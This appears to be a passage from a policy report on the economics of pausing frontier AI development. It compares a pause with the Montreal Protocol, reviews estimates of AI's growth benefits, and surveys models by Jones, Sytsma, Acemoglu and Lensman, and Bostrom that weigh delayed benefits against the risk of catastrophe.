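Environment Canada's *Montreal Protocol, 1987-1997* estimated the treaty's costs by comparing it with a world in which the use of ozone-depleting chemicals kept growing at its historical rate. The French edition (Government of Canada, 1997) puts the costs from 1987 to 2060 at 235 billion dollars and the benefits at 459 billion. The net gain of 224 billion leaves out health benefits such as 20.6 million fewer cases of skin cancer and 333,500 fewer deaths from it. The dollars are probably Canadian, since India Environment Portal's *The road ahead* (1997) gives the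 economic benefits as US$330 billion.

Civilians gave up 235 billion dollars to avoid damage worth 459 billion. By the condition in the two-state example, governments would have been right to sign if they had thought the damage more than about 51% likely, even without counting the cancers. The AI thresholds in that example are much lower because it assumes that the loss from a catastrophe would be 22 times the net gain from development, while the ozone damage was only about twice the cost of preventing it.

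The cost was modest because manufacturers switched to other chemicals and processes, so people didn't have to give up refrigerators. The total of 235 billion dollars over 73 years is about 3 billion a year for the whole world. edie's *Canada’s success with ozone proves it can achieve Kyoto targets* describes a report on Canada's experience, whose lesson was that industry tends to exaggerate both the costs and the technical obstacles. Supporters of a pause could fairly apply this to the warnings of AI companies, although those companies have less often exaggerated what the next model would do for their customers than sceptics expected.

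Some of the substitutes, called hydrofluorocarbons, spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments amended the protocol in 2016 to phase them down too. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) estimates that this will avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

Substitutes for CFCs probably also helped to keep the Montreal Protocol together, because countries gave up less by staying in it as the substitutes improved. According to the Government of Canada's *The Montreal Protocol*, 197 countries have ratified it. Finke reports that none has withdrawn, although a member may leave after four years if it gives a year's notice. Japan, by contrast, gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty, which expired two years later. Members of a frontier pause would probably give up more each year by staying in.

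The treaties that limited battleships and CFCs did not restrain a general-purpose technology. Battleships had no civilian customers, and although CFCs had many, they had only a few uses, and a refrigerator that runs on another gas keeps food just as cold. Buyers of a frontier model, by contrast, want the abilities that a pause would withhold, and only another frontier model could provide all of them. Narrower AI tools might provide some, though Carlsmith suspects that they would replace less than their advocates hope.

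The Montreal Protocol phased out CFCs but left chemists free to keep improving their science, which they used to develop substitutes. A frontier pause is more like an agreement to stop improving the tools of chemistry in general. Under such an agreement, chemists could have kept using their existing tools, but finding substitutes might have taken longer.

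## How large are the benefits a pause would delay?

The civilian gain of 10 in the two-state example was only an illustration. Economists' estimates of AI's real benefits differ widely. At the low end, AI adds less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to productivity growth. At the high end, Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a model in which the economy could grow by more than 20% a year once AI had automated 30% of useful tasks. Hardly anyone would notice a year's delay in the first case. In the second, a year of growth at the usual 2% instead of 20% would leave the economy about 15% smaller than without the delay.

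### One formula, different inputs

Several economists start from nearly the same formula to estimate the gain in total factor productivity from AI. They multiply the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, the share of those tasks on which firms will use it, the saving on each task, and labour's share of income. Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and is the usual measure of technological progress.

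The economist Daron Acemoglu's inputs in 2024 were 20%, 23%, 27% and 53.5%, which multiply to a gain of 0.66% over ten years. In *AI and Growth* (2024), Aghion and Bunel used the same formula with their own reading of the evidence and got a gain ten times as large. The third set of inputs below comes from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), an Anthropic Institute paper by Korinek, Jones and colleagues. The MIT Stone Center made the comparison.

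| | Tasks AI affects | Share of those done with AI | Saving per task | Labour's share | Productivity gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.07 points |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 0.68 points |
| Anthropic, modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 | 60% | 0.12 points |
| Anthropic, substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | 60% | 0.51 points |
| Anthropic, extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 60% | 2.10 points |

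The Anthropic savings are on a logarithmic scale, where 0.80 means AI cuts the cost of a task by about 55%. Aghion and Bunel's inputs are each between 1.07 and 3 times as large as Acemoglu's. No single difference looks outlandish, but together they produce the tenfold gap. Aghion and Bunel also made an estimate by comparing AI with past technological revolutions, and got 0.8 to 1.3 points a year.

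Acemoglu's inputs now look low for what AI can do. When he chose them, frontier models could complete software tasks of about four minutes. The inputs may be more accurate for how much firms use AI, since most firms still use it lightly.

In the Anthropic paper, American GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial one and 32% higher in the extreme one. GDP rises by more than productivity because firms also add capital. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that in the extreme scenario the economy is growing by 15% a year by 2030, but labour's share of income has fallen from 60% to 45% and unemployment is nearly 12%. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers about AI's progress and use were close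 to the substantial scenario.

Anton Korinek and Peter McCrory work for Anthropic, which earns more if people expect large benefits from AI. They state in their paper that the views are their own, and they report the job losses as prominently as the growth.

### Weak links

Charles Jones of Stanford gives the best-known reason to expect slow gains even from very capable AI. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he thinks that AI may well speed up growth, but that "weak links", the steps AI does not improve, will hold it back. People today have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as people had in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his example of the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed while nearly everything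 else worked.

Suppose an accountant spends ten hours on each client, five preparing figures and five in conversation. If AI prepares the figures ten times faster, each client takes 5.5 hours and the accountant can serve 82% more of them. If a later model prepares them a hundred times faster, each client takes 5.05 hours, which raises the number of clients by only another 9%. Faster preparation alone can never more than double the original number. A model that could also handle the conversations would remove that limit. The next frontier model could therefore be worth very little or a great deal, depending on whether it gets better at what AI already does or takes over something that only people could do.

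In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) looked for weak links in the history of American industries. They find that within a given task, machines' productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers', so automation raises productivity mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. But people still do the remaining tasks, and these limit total output. According to figures that *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) takes from the paper, output would be 4% higher by 2040, a gain of roughly 0.3 points a year, and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary.

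Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI's abilities to grow explosively but doubt that the economy will. Writing in a personal capacity, they consider annual growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They advise readers to think first about how rich people will be. An economy that grows by 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years, while one that grows by 16.6% a year is ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30.

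Moll and Imas accept that ordinary growth theory allows explosive growth, because machines that replace workers remove the shortage of labour, but several things would all have to happen. Automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy, including its messy jobs, and AI would have to automate research. People would have to keep spending heavily on what AI makes cheap, instead of on land or on services they want from another person. Someone would have to buy the extra output, firms would have to invest to produce it, and AI-enabled cyberattacks would have to stay rare enough not to destroy much of the gain. Moll and Imas have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% every year through 2033.

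Their baseline is still more than double the usual 2%, so it offers little support for the view that a pause would be cheap.

### Tool World and Agent World

All these estimates compare an economy that has AI with one that doesn't. A government considering limits has to compare two economies that both have AI but differ in what the AI is allowed to do. Sytsma, whose model of economic leads is described above, makes such a comparison in an earlier RAND report, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025). In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", AI agents can do any job at least as well as a person and can copy themselves.

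Output in the model is

output = K^0.35 × [A(H + ωN)]^0.65

Here K is capital, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers, N is the number of AI agents and ω is the number of workers each agent is worth, from 1 to 10. In Tool World, N is zero. If an economy with 100 workers adds 100 agents, each worth one worker, its labour doubles and output rises by 57%, even if capital and technology stay the same. If capital also doubles, output doubles. Agent World can keep adding agents as long as it can buy computing hardware, whereas labour in Tool World grows only when the population does.

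Technology improves through research, and ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. In the model, tools make each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive, but the number of researchers still depends on the number of people. Agents can do research themselves, and after a "takeoff" year, which Sytsma sets between 2026 and 2030, their number can grow faster than the hardware they run on.

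Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different inputs, with each run covering 2025 to 2045. Growth averaged 1.8% a year without AI, 2.0% in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World. The gap between Tool World and Agent World averaged 3.8 percentage points, but the median was 2.6. By 2045 the Agent World economy was on average about 3.6 times as large as the Tool World one, though a few extreme runs raised that average a lot. With the median gap of 2.6 points, it would be only about 65% larger.

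The result depends most on how many agents a unit of computing power can run, a number almost nobody knows. Sytsma varied it a thousandfold and called it "highly speculative". In 2% of runs, the agents were so few or so inefficient that Tool World grew slightly faster than the world with agents.

Sytsma then estimated that Tool World's safety, or any other advantage missing from the model, would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times annual GDP to make up for the lost output. The lower figure is for a very cautious planner, who gives most weight to the runs in which agents add little. These figures are small compared with an economy 3.6 times as large because most of the gain comes late and Sytsma discounts future output by 8% a year, so a dollar of output in 2045 counts for about 21 cents. If the growth gap continued after 2045, the range would rise to 2.4 to 7.7 times GDP.

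In the earlier two-state condition, these figures would stand in for b − c, the net gain lost under a permanent restriction. Sytsma calls the threshold "relatively modest", given how much a catastrophe might cost.

Agent World assumes that people have already made AI safe. Its agents work reliably for human ends, and neither accidents nor mass unemployment slows the economy. Sytsma assumes this to find an upper bound on the benefits. The 3.8 points are what agents might add if they were safe, so the figure isn't evidence that building them now would be worth the risk.

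The comparison also concerns a 20-year restriction, and a two-year pause would give up far less. A pause in late 2026 would also leave the world with more than tools, since existing models already work for hours without help and would stay in use. They are far from Sytsma's agents, which can replace any worker, but they might provide some of the benefits that separate the two worlds in Sytsma's model.

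RAND has no stake in selling AI. Donors to Sytsma's research include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who also fund work on the dangers of AI, though RAND says donors do not influence its findings.

### The price of a year

Sytsma comes closer to the cost of a pause by estimating the value of bringing the takeoff forward by one year. With future output discounted at 8%, the median estimate is 0.6 times annual GDP, and the runs range from 0.2 at the fifth percentile to 3.8 at the ninety-fifth. The median is 0.7 at a 5% discount rate and 0.4 at 12%. Using the 8% median, Sytsma values each month at about 5% of GDP, or $1.4 trillion for the United States.

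These figures probably overstate what AI contributes. Sytsma takes the model's path of output, shifts all of it from the takeoff on a year earlier, and adds up the differences, rather than rerunning the model with an earlier takeoff. This counts ordinary growth along with the growth that agents cause. By the same method, an economy without AI, growing at 1.8% a year, would gain about 0.2 times GDP, which would leave roughly 0.4 of the median 0.6 attributable to AI. But the calculation stops in 2045, so it leaves out anything a delay would cost after that.

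Sytsma suggests that a delay of about 24 months would cost the 1.2 times GDP that safety has to be worth for the most cautious planner. But the 1.2 includes only growth beyond Tool World's, while the monthly figure includes all growth. Excluding ordinary growth from the monthly figure would move the limit closer to three years.

A simpler calculation needs no model. Suppose that an economy would grow 2% a year without new frontier AI and faster with it, and that a pause keeps growth at 2% for one extra year.

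| Growth with new frontier AI | Output in each later year, after a one-year delay | How far behind the economy runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.5% lower | About 2 months |
| 4% | 1.9% lower | About 6 months |
| 15% | 11.3% lower | About 10 months |

In the middle row, an economy with an output of 100 reaches 104 after a year without a pause and 102 after a year with one. After ten years it reaches 148 without the pause and 145 with it, and the gap is still 1.9%. The paused economy is less than a year behind because it still grows by 2% during the pause.

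The first row is close to the growth rate that Anthropic's modest scenario reaches by 2030, when AI adds just under half a point. The second is at the low end of what Moll and Imas consider reasonable, and the third is the rate that Anthropic's extreme scenario reaches by 2030. If output growth rose by only 0.07 points, the figure that Acemoglu's inputs give for productivity, the loss would be about 0.07%. Every figure would be smaller if existing models raised growth above 2% during the pause.

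The gap lasts until growth slows or the economy catches up. It might catch up if researchers kept having ideas during the pause and developers could use them quickly afterwards. In the middle row, two years of growth at 5% instead of 4% would close nearly all of the gap.

Whether output catches up after a pause depends on what kind of technology AI turns out to be. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. A light bulb raises productivity growth only until everyone has one. If AI were like that and raised output by a further 1% each year for ten years, a one-year delay would leave output about 1% lower for ten years and then no lower, a total loss of about a tenth of one year's output. A dynamo or a microscope raises growth for longer because people keep inventing with it, so the loss from a delay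 would also last longer.

### A trillion dollars for a tenth of a point

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, has argued against pauses by drawing on "A little progress is worth a trillion dollars", an April 2026 post by the economist Matt Clancy in *What's New Under the Sun*. The post is about the value of faster progress in general and doesn't discuss AI pauses.

Clancy supposes that American income per person grows by 2.1% for one year instead of the usual 2%, and then returns to 2% growth. Income is about $90,000 per person, so the extra 0.1 percentage points are worth $90 each. Since later growth builds on the higher level, Clancy counts that $90 every year for 25 years, about the average American's remaining working life. Across 340 million Americans, this comes to $765 billion. Clancy also assumes that medicine advances 5% faster in that one year, which adds 1.8 days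 to each life, and values those days at $479 billion. The total is about $1.2 trillion, and a more careful calculation that includes discounting and future generations gives the same figure.

If an extra tenth of a point of growth for a single year is worth this much, a pause that removes several whole points for a year must cost many trillions of dollars. In the delay example, the income part alone would come to about $4 trillion if growth would otherwise have been 2.5%, $15 trillion at 4%, and $99 trillion at 15%. The $15 trillion figure is half a year of American GDP, in the same range as Sytsma's. The health part is harder to scale up, because drugs would still have to go through clinical trials.

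This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a pause must be cheap because it is short, since a year's lost growth keeps costing people money long after the year is over. But Clancy's arithmetic depends on the economy never making up the lost growth. That assumption is fair for a lucky year of extra progress but less safe for a pause, because developers could return to work with better chips and a stock of untried ideas. The $15 trillion figure also depends on frontier AI otherwise doubling American growth at once, which few economists expect.

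A high cost also doesn't show that a pause would be a bad choice. By Clancy's method, the total income of the same 340 million people over the same 25 years is worth $765 trillion, so a small reduction in the chance of losing it would also be worth trillions. Krier's argument shows that a pause would have to achieve something substantial to justify its cost, but it doesn't show that a pause can't do so.

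### If the building stops

A pause could also interrupt an investment boom. Unlike opportunity cost, this harm comes from the sudden change and fades as workers and investors move to other projects. Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, distinguishes between growth from building data centres and the growth that follows when firms use AI widely, and thinks most of the second kind is still to come.

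The AI boom has raised American output less than its size suggests. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate that data-centre construction has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported. Including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices, the total is about 0.6%. In the model, GDP would fall by roughly the same amount if construction stopped and the share gains vanished.

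Neil Shearing, group chief economist at Capital Economics, similarly estimates that a pullback in AI investment would take about 0.3 percentage points off American growth, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). Taiwan and Korea, which make much of the equipment, would probably suffer more. Shearing's colleague Stephen Brown thinks an American recession is unlikely as long as demand for AI services stays firm. A pause that left existing models in use would help sustain that demand, although companies would have less reason to build data centres for training.

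Some of this may happen without a pause. Ma (2026) reports in *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year* that Capital Economics expects AI investment to slow in 2027 and fall in 2028, and share prices to end 2027 about 12% below their level of early November 2026. However, the largest cloud companies' current plans would raise investment by $500 billion over 2026 levels.

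That last figure comes from Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), which also reports that a panel of macroeconomists named a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause of the next American recession. However, their most common answer for when that recession would start was 2029 or later.

The danger is mostly a fall in share prices. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) uses an estimate that Americans spend about 2.7 cents less a year for each dollar their shares lose. A $3 trillion fall would therefore cut annual spending by about $80 billion, which would slow growth but not turn it negative. A pause that surprised investors could cause a larger fall, and panic can do damage that this estimate doesn't capture.

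In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) replies to a reader who feared that an international agreement to slow AI would "tank" the economy. He argues that the resources that go into AI would otherwise be used elsewhere, so subtracting data-centre construction from GDP does not show that the economy would barely grow without it. An electrician who wires a data centre can wire a block of flats, and lower interest rates would encourage someone to build the flats. Furman's model has the same mechanism in reverse, with the AI boom raising interest rates and holding back housing. A specialist in AI chips would take longer than the electrician to find equally useful work.

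The disruption might thus cost well under 1% of GDP for a year or two, or several times that in a financial crisis. In the middle row of the delay example, the loss is 1.9% of output every year until the economy catches up. Adding shareholders' losses to that figure would count some of the same loss twice, because shares are partly a claim on the profits that the delayed output would have brought.

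### What the next model would add

Nearly every estimate in this literature measures the value of AI as a whole, but a pause would delay only the benefits that better models would add. Korinek and colleagues compare each scenario with an economy that has no AI, and the formula they share with Acemoglu doesn't distinguish tasks that present models can do from tasks that need better ones.

The formula can at least show how much this matters. Suppose a pause held AI at the abilities of Anthropic's modest scenario, so that it affected 20% of tasks and saved less on each, while use spread as widely as in the substantial scenario. Productivity would then rise by about 1.4% over six years, instead of 3.2% in the full substantial scenario. The loss from the pause would be 1.8 percentage points, a little over half of the 3.2% suggested by a comparison with no AI. The loss would be smaller if today's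 models are already better than the modest scenario assumes, as they may well be, and larger if firms adopt AI mainly because the models keep improving.

Other estimates are largely about adoption, which could continue during a pause. Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank, expects AI could add up to 0.4 percentage points a year to euro area productivity growth over the next decade if firms adopt it quickly (Business AM, *Snellere invoering van AI kan productiviteit in de eurozone fors verhogen*, 2026). Korinek told NPR that even amazing AI will have no economic impact if nobody uses it (Michigan Public, *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact*, 2026).

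But the formula also leaves out much of what might make the next models special. The Anthropic paper excludes advances in robotics and some ways AI could speed up its own development, so it calls its estimate of AI's effect on innovation "likely a lower bound". In Sytsma's runs, agents raised growth only slightly when they did less than a quarter of the research, but by more than 25 points a year by 2045 when they did more than 90% of it. If the largest benefits do come from AI that takes over research, a pause would delay those benefits most, because that ability is also what most worries supporters of a pause.

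## How should delayed benefits be weighed against the risk of catastrophe?

Giving up a technology that is only a weapon can be worthwhile even if it prevents no catastrophe, so the diplomats who limited battleships in 1922 did not have to agree on the value of a human life or on how much to care about people born centuries later. A government considering a pause on frontier AI can't avoid these questions, because it has to weigh better medicine and higher incomes against a chance that everyone dies.

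Economists and philosophers have modeled this tradeoff, and their conclusions range from refusing almost any risk of extinction in exchange for advanced AI to accepting a risk as high as 97%.

### What extra wealth is worth

Charles Jones expects weak links to slow AI's effect on growth, but has also asked how much people should risk if growth takes off. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that advanced AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but might kill everyone, with the same small probability in each year of use. Another year of use is worth the risk as long as

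δv ≤ g

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and economists typically value a year of life at around $250,000, so v is about 6. If δ is 1%, the expected loss from another year of AI is 0.06 and the gain is 0.10, so people should go ahead. If δ is 2%, the loss rises to 0.12, so they should never start. Jones says these risk figures are "completely made up" and chose them to show how much the decision depends on them.

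As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises. At a yearly risk of 1%, they should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls (the curvature of utility). Under log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. They should then run the AI for 40 years, until they consume 55 times as much as today, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction over that period.

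Economists describe the curvature of utility with a number, γ, which is 1 for log utility. If γ is 2, well-being today is 6 in Jones's units. Doubling consumption raises it to 6.5, doubling again raises it to 6.75, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. In that case, people should stop after four and a half years, having raised their consumption by 57% and run a total risk of 4%.

In a second model, Jones treats the danger as a one-time risk at the start and compares an economy with AI to one without it that grows by 2% a year. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

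| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost log (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because well-being is already close to its ceiling. Extra years of life don't lose value as extra dollars do, since a person's 150th year can be as good as the 50th. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With Jones's 1% discount rate, the expected value of future life would rise from 50 years' worth to 67. That alone would justify a 25% chance of losing everything. Medicine is therefore the strongest civilian argument for AI in this model, although most of the growth estimates discussed earlier leave it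 out.

Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, because each person's risk of dying is the same. Many people think a chance of extinction is much worse, and counting it that way would lower every figure in the table. The table also compares AI now with no AI ever, whereas a pause would delay AI and might reduce the risk. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends Jones's model to cover pauses during which safety improves. After correcting a coding error in August 2025, Houlden found cases in which a pause is the best choice.

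### Adopting slowly to learn

Some catastrophes would not cause extinction, and people may learn how likely such catastrophes are in time to act. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider a new technology that many sectors could use but that might cause a disaster, for example through misuse. Each year without a disaster makes the technology look safer. If a disaster strikes, some sectors will not be able to switch back to the old technology.

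A rearranged version of the condition in their online appendix says that a sector should adopt the technology when

α − R ≥ μλη × [(H − α)/(ρ − g₁) + R/(ρ − g₀)]

The left side is the yearly gain, where α is output under the new technology and R is output under the old one. On the right, μ is the probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly chance of a disaster if it is, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket is the present value of a trapped sector's losses, which are damage of H a year and the missed output of the old technology. The discount rate is ρ, and the two technologies improve at rates g₁ and g₀.

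Suppose a bank would produce 1 with AI and 0.8 without it, and a disaster would do damage of 1.5 a year. If ρ − g₁ is 2% and ρ − g₀ is 4%, the bracket comes to 45. With μ at 50%, λ at 10% and η at 20%, the expected cost is 0.45 a year, more than the gain of 0.2, so the bank should wait. If years without a disaster bring μ down to 20%, the expected cost falls to 0.18 and the bank should adopt. A business that could do less damage could start sooner, so adoption across the economy should be gradual. It typically speeds up over time.

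Faster improvement can be a reason for more caution, because the damage grows with the technology's productivity. If ρ − g₁ fell to 1% because AI was improving faster, the bracket would rise to 70 and the cost to 0.28, so the bank should go back to waiting. But if every sector could switch back after a disaster, η would be zero and there would be no reason to delay adopting any technology that beat the old one.

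Acemoglu and Lensman would slow the use of AI in risky sectors while AI itself went on improving. A frontier pause would instead stop AI from improving while its use continued. Their argument supports a pause only if building the next model is the irreversible step, for example because nobody could recall a model that had escaped its developers. The argument also requires that people learn something by waiting. During a pause they would learn a lot about existing models, but less about dangers that appear only in stronger ones.

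Gans (2024), who also studies how fast society should adopt AI when its harms are uncertain, points out that legal uncertainty can discourage invention well beyond what the law targets. Galasso and Luo found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability law would be extended.

### When faster growth is safer

Jones's second model assumes that a world without advanced AI faces no risk of extinction. But if some dangerous technology already exists, stagnation is dangerous too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, find that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes a society both richer and safer.

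Suppose engineered pathogens give humanity a 1% yearly chance of extinction until someone invents a good defence. If that takes 20 years, the total risk is about 18%. If all technology advances twice as fast, the defence arrives in 10 years and the total risk is about 10%. A richer society is also willing to give up more for safety, for the same reason that v rises in Jones's model. Yearly risk could then rise at first and later fall, a pattern called an existential risk Kuznets curve, and faster growth would make the safer years arrive sooner.

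Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, distinguishes state risk, which builds up for as long as a situation lasts, like the threat from the pathogens, from transition risk, which comes from a single step, such as switching on the first superintelligence. Moving faster shortens exposure to state risk, but it doesn't make the step any safer, and it leaves less time to prepare. If all other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work lowers the transition risk by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

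The 2024 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper describes an acceleration that affects every sector equally. A frontier pause would slow one technology, so their result doesn't directly count against it. If the next AI model carries most of the transition risk, holding it back while vaccine research continues could be the safest course. But frontier AI is a general-purpose technology, so a pause would probably slow vaccine research too, and this would matter more the longer the pause lasted.

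Others doubt that wealth brings safety. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter replying to an early version of the argument notes that states build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. *Summary: High risk, low reward*, which condenses a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, objects that the early version ties risk to consumption, when new technology is the more plausible source. If technology is the source, a rich society that keeps inventing may never reach the safer years.

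### What delay costs people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a superintelligence under human control could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. A one-year pause would delay every cure by a year even if clinical trials were slow, though the harm would then fall on a later group of patients.

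The average person alive today can expect to live about 40 more years. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, the figure would be about 1,400. If superintelligence achieved this, building it would raise life expectancy at any extinction risk below 97%, because the chance of survival multiplied by 1,400 would be more than 40. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

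These limits apply to a choice between launching at once and never launching. Bostrom also lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. In this version, they should keep waiting as long as

rp > (1 − p)m − n

Here p is the current risk of catastrophe from a launch, and r is the yearly rate at which research lowers it. The yearly death rate is m (2.5%) before a launch and n (0.07%) after a successful one. The left side is roughly how much another year of research would lower the risk. The right side is roughly the share of people who would die during that year but would have survived a launch. If p is 20% and research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the left side is 2.1% and the right side is 1.9%, so waiting is barely worthwhile.

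The table shows Bostrom's best delays for different starting risks.

| Share of the risk removed each year | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
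| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and research lowers it at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, people die waiting for the benefits while the risk barely falls, and a short delay is enough if research is very fast.

Discounting future years can reverse the answer. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts as about 33 years and one of 40 years counts as 18. A 50% chance of the longer life is worth only about 16 years, so people should never launch if research couldn't lower the risk. Without discounting, they should launch at once. Bostrom's fuller model includes this discount rate, makes life after a launch twice as good, and gives the later years of a very long life less value. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 1.1 years, which leaves an 18% chance of extinction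 at launch.

Bostrom still favours a pause under some conditions, especially if it comes late. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the dangerous system itself to test. In one scenario, that system is five years away. Once it is ready, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for a few months, 25% a year for the following year, and slowly after that. The best pause starts when the system is ready and lasts nine months if today's risk is 20%, or 1.3 years if it is 50%. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and would even speed up development in the years before the pause.

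A pause that began well before that point would be spent on weaker systems. But waiting for the right moment works only if governments recognise it and can stop everyone then. This could be difficult if AI were already designing its own successors and improving from week to week.

Medical progress that doesn't depend on superintelligence would also justify a longer pause, because fewer people would die during it. In the five-year scenario with a 50% starting risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if such progress lowers death rates to the level of a healthy 20-year-old. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would achieve this quickly, because treatments must pass long trials and reach patients around the world.

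### If future people count

Twenty-three years earlier, Bostrom had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. "Astronomical Waste", his 2003 paper, counts everyone who might ever live. If civilisation could last for billions of years, a delay of a few decades would take away a tiny fraction of the future that extinction would destroy entirely. Since one percent of a billion years is ten million years, Bostrom concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

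The two papers don't contradict each other, since the later one deliberately considers only the interests of existing people and leaves the wider view for future work. But the mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Bostrom must take responsibility for choosing which analysis to publish first. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that most people care about more than the length and comfort of their own lives. He suspects that few would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

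Readers raised similar points in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Jan Kulveit noted that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that a count of life-years leaves these wishes out. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a longer delay but concern for ageing parents favours a shorter one, and that the existing-people view might be part of a more plausible position. Others argued over how much people care about distant generations. One reader pointed to rules for storing nuclear waste over centuries, while another cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked directly, did not find human extinction uniquely bad.

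Even moderate concern for future people greatly lengthens the best delay in Bostrom's model. One reader reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20%, falling by a tenth each year, the best delay grew from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%.

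Thorstad's challenge applies to the other extreme, the view in "Astronomical Waste". If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, it can expect to survive only about four more centuries. Preventing extinction now would then save a few centuries on average, instead of billions of years. The argument for accepting an enormous delay therefore works only if the danger is temporary. It is strongest if AI is a single dangerous step after which the world becomes much safer.

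### What a one-year pause would have to achieve

We can use Jones's and Bostrom's assumptions to calculate the value of the same pause, although they don't do so themselves. Suppose launching advanced AI today carries a 4% risk of extinction, and a pause would delay the launch by one year.

| Assumptions | Cut in risk needed to justify the year |
|---|---|
| Jones, γ = 2, AI brings 10% growth | 0.1 points |
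| The same, and AI also halves the death rate | 0.6 points |
| Jones, log utility, AI brings 10% growth | 0.7 points |
| Bostrom in 2026, existing people could live 1,400 years | 2.4 points |
| Bostrom in 2003, all future people count | About 0.0000001 points |

If a year of research removed a tenth of the risk, the risk would fall by 0.4 percentage points. That would be enough to justify a one-year pause under the assumptions in the first and last rows, but not under those in between. If the risk today were 20%, the same research would lower it by 2 points. That would justify the pause under every row, because the reduction that Bostrom's 2026 assumptions require would fall to just under 2 points.

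The size of the risk and the speed of safety research therefore matter even to people who agree about ethics, and both are very uncertain. Bostrom's tables cover risks from 1% to 99%, and rates of safety progress from zero to removing 99% of the risk each year. One reader put the chance of disaster well above 50%. Another said that survival could be worse than death if a few powerful people used AI to rule everyone else. But Bostrom notes that an AI that escaped human control might not kill everyone, so the risk of extinction could be lower than the risk of losing control.

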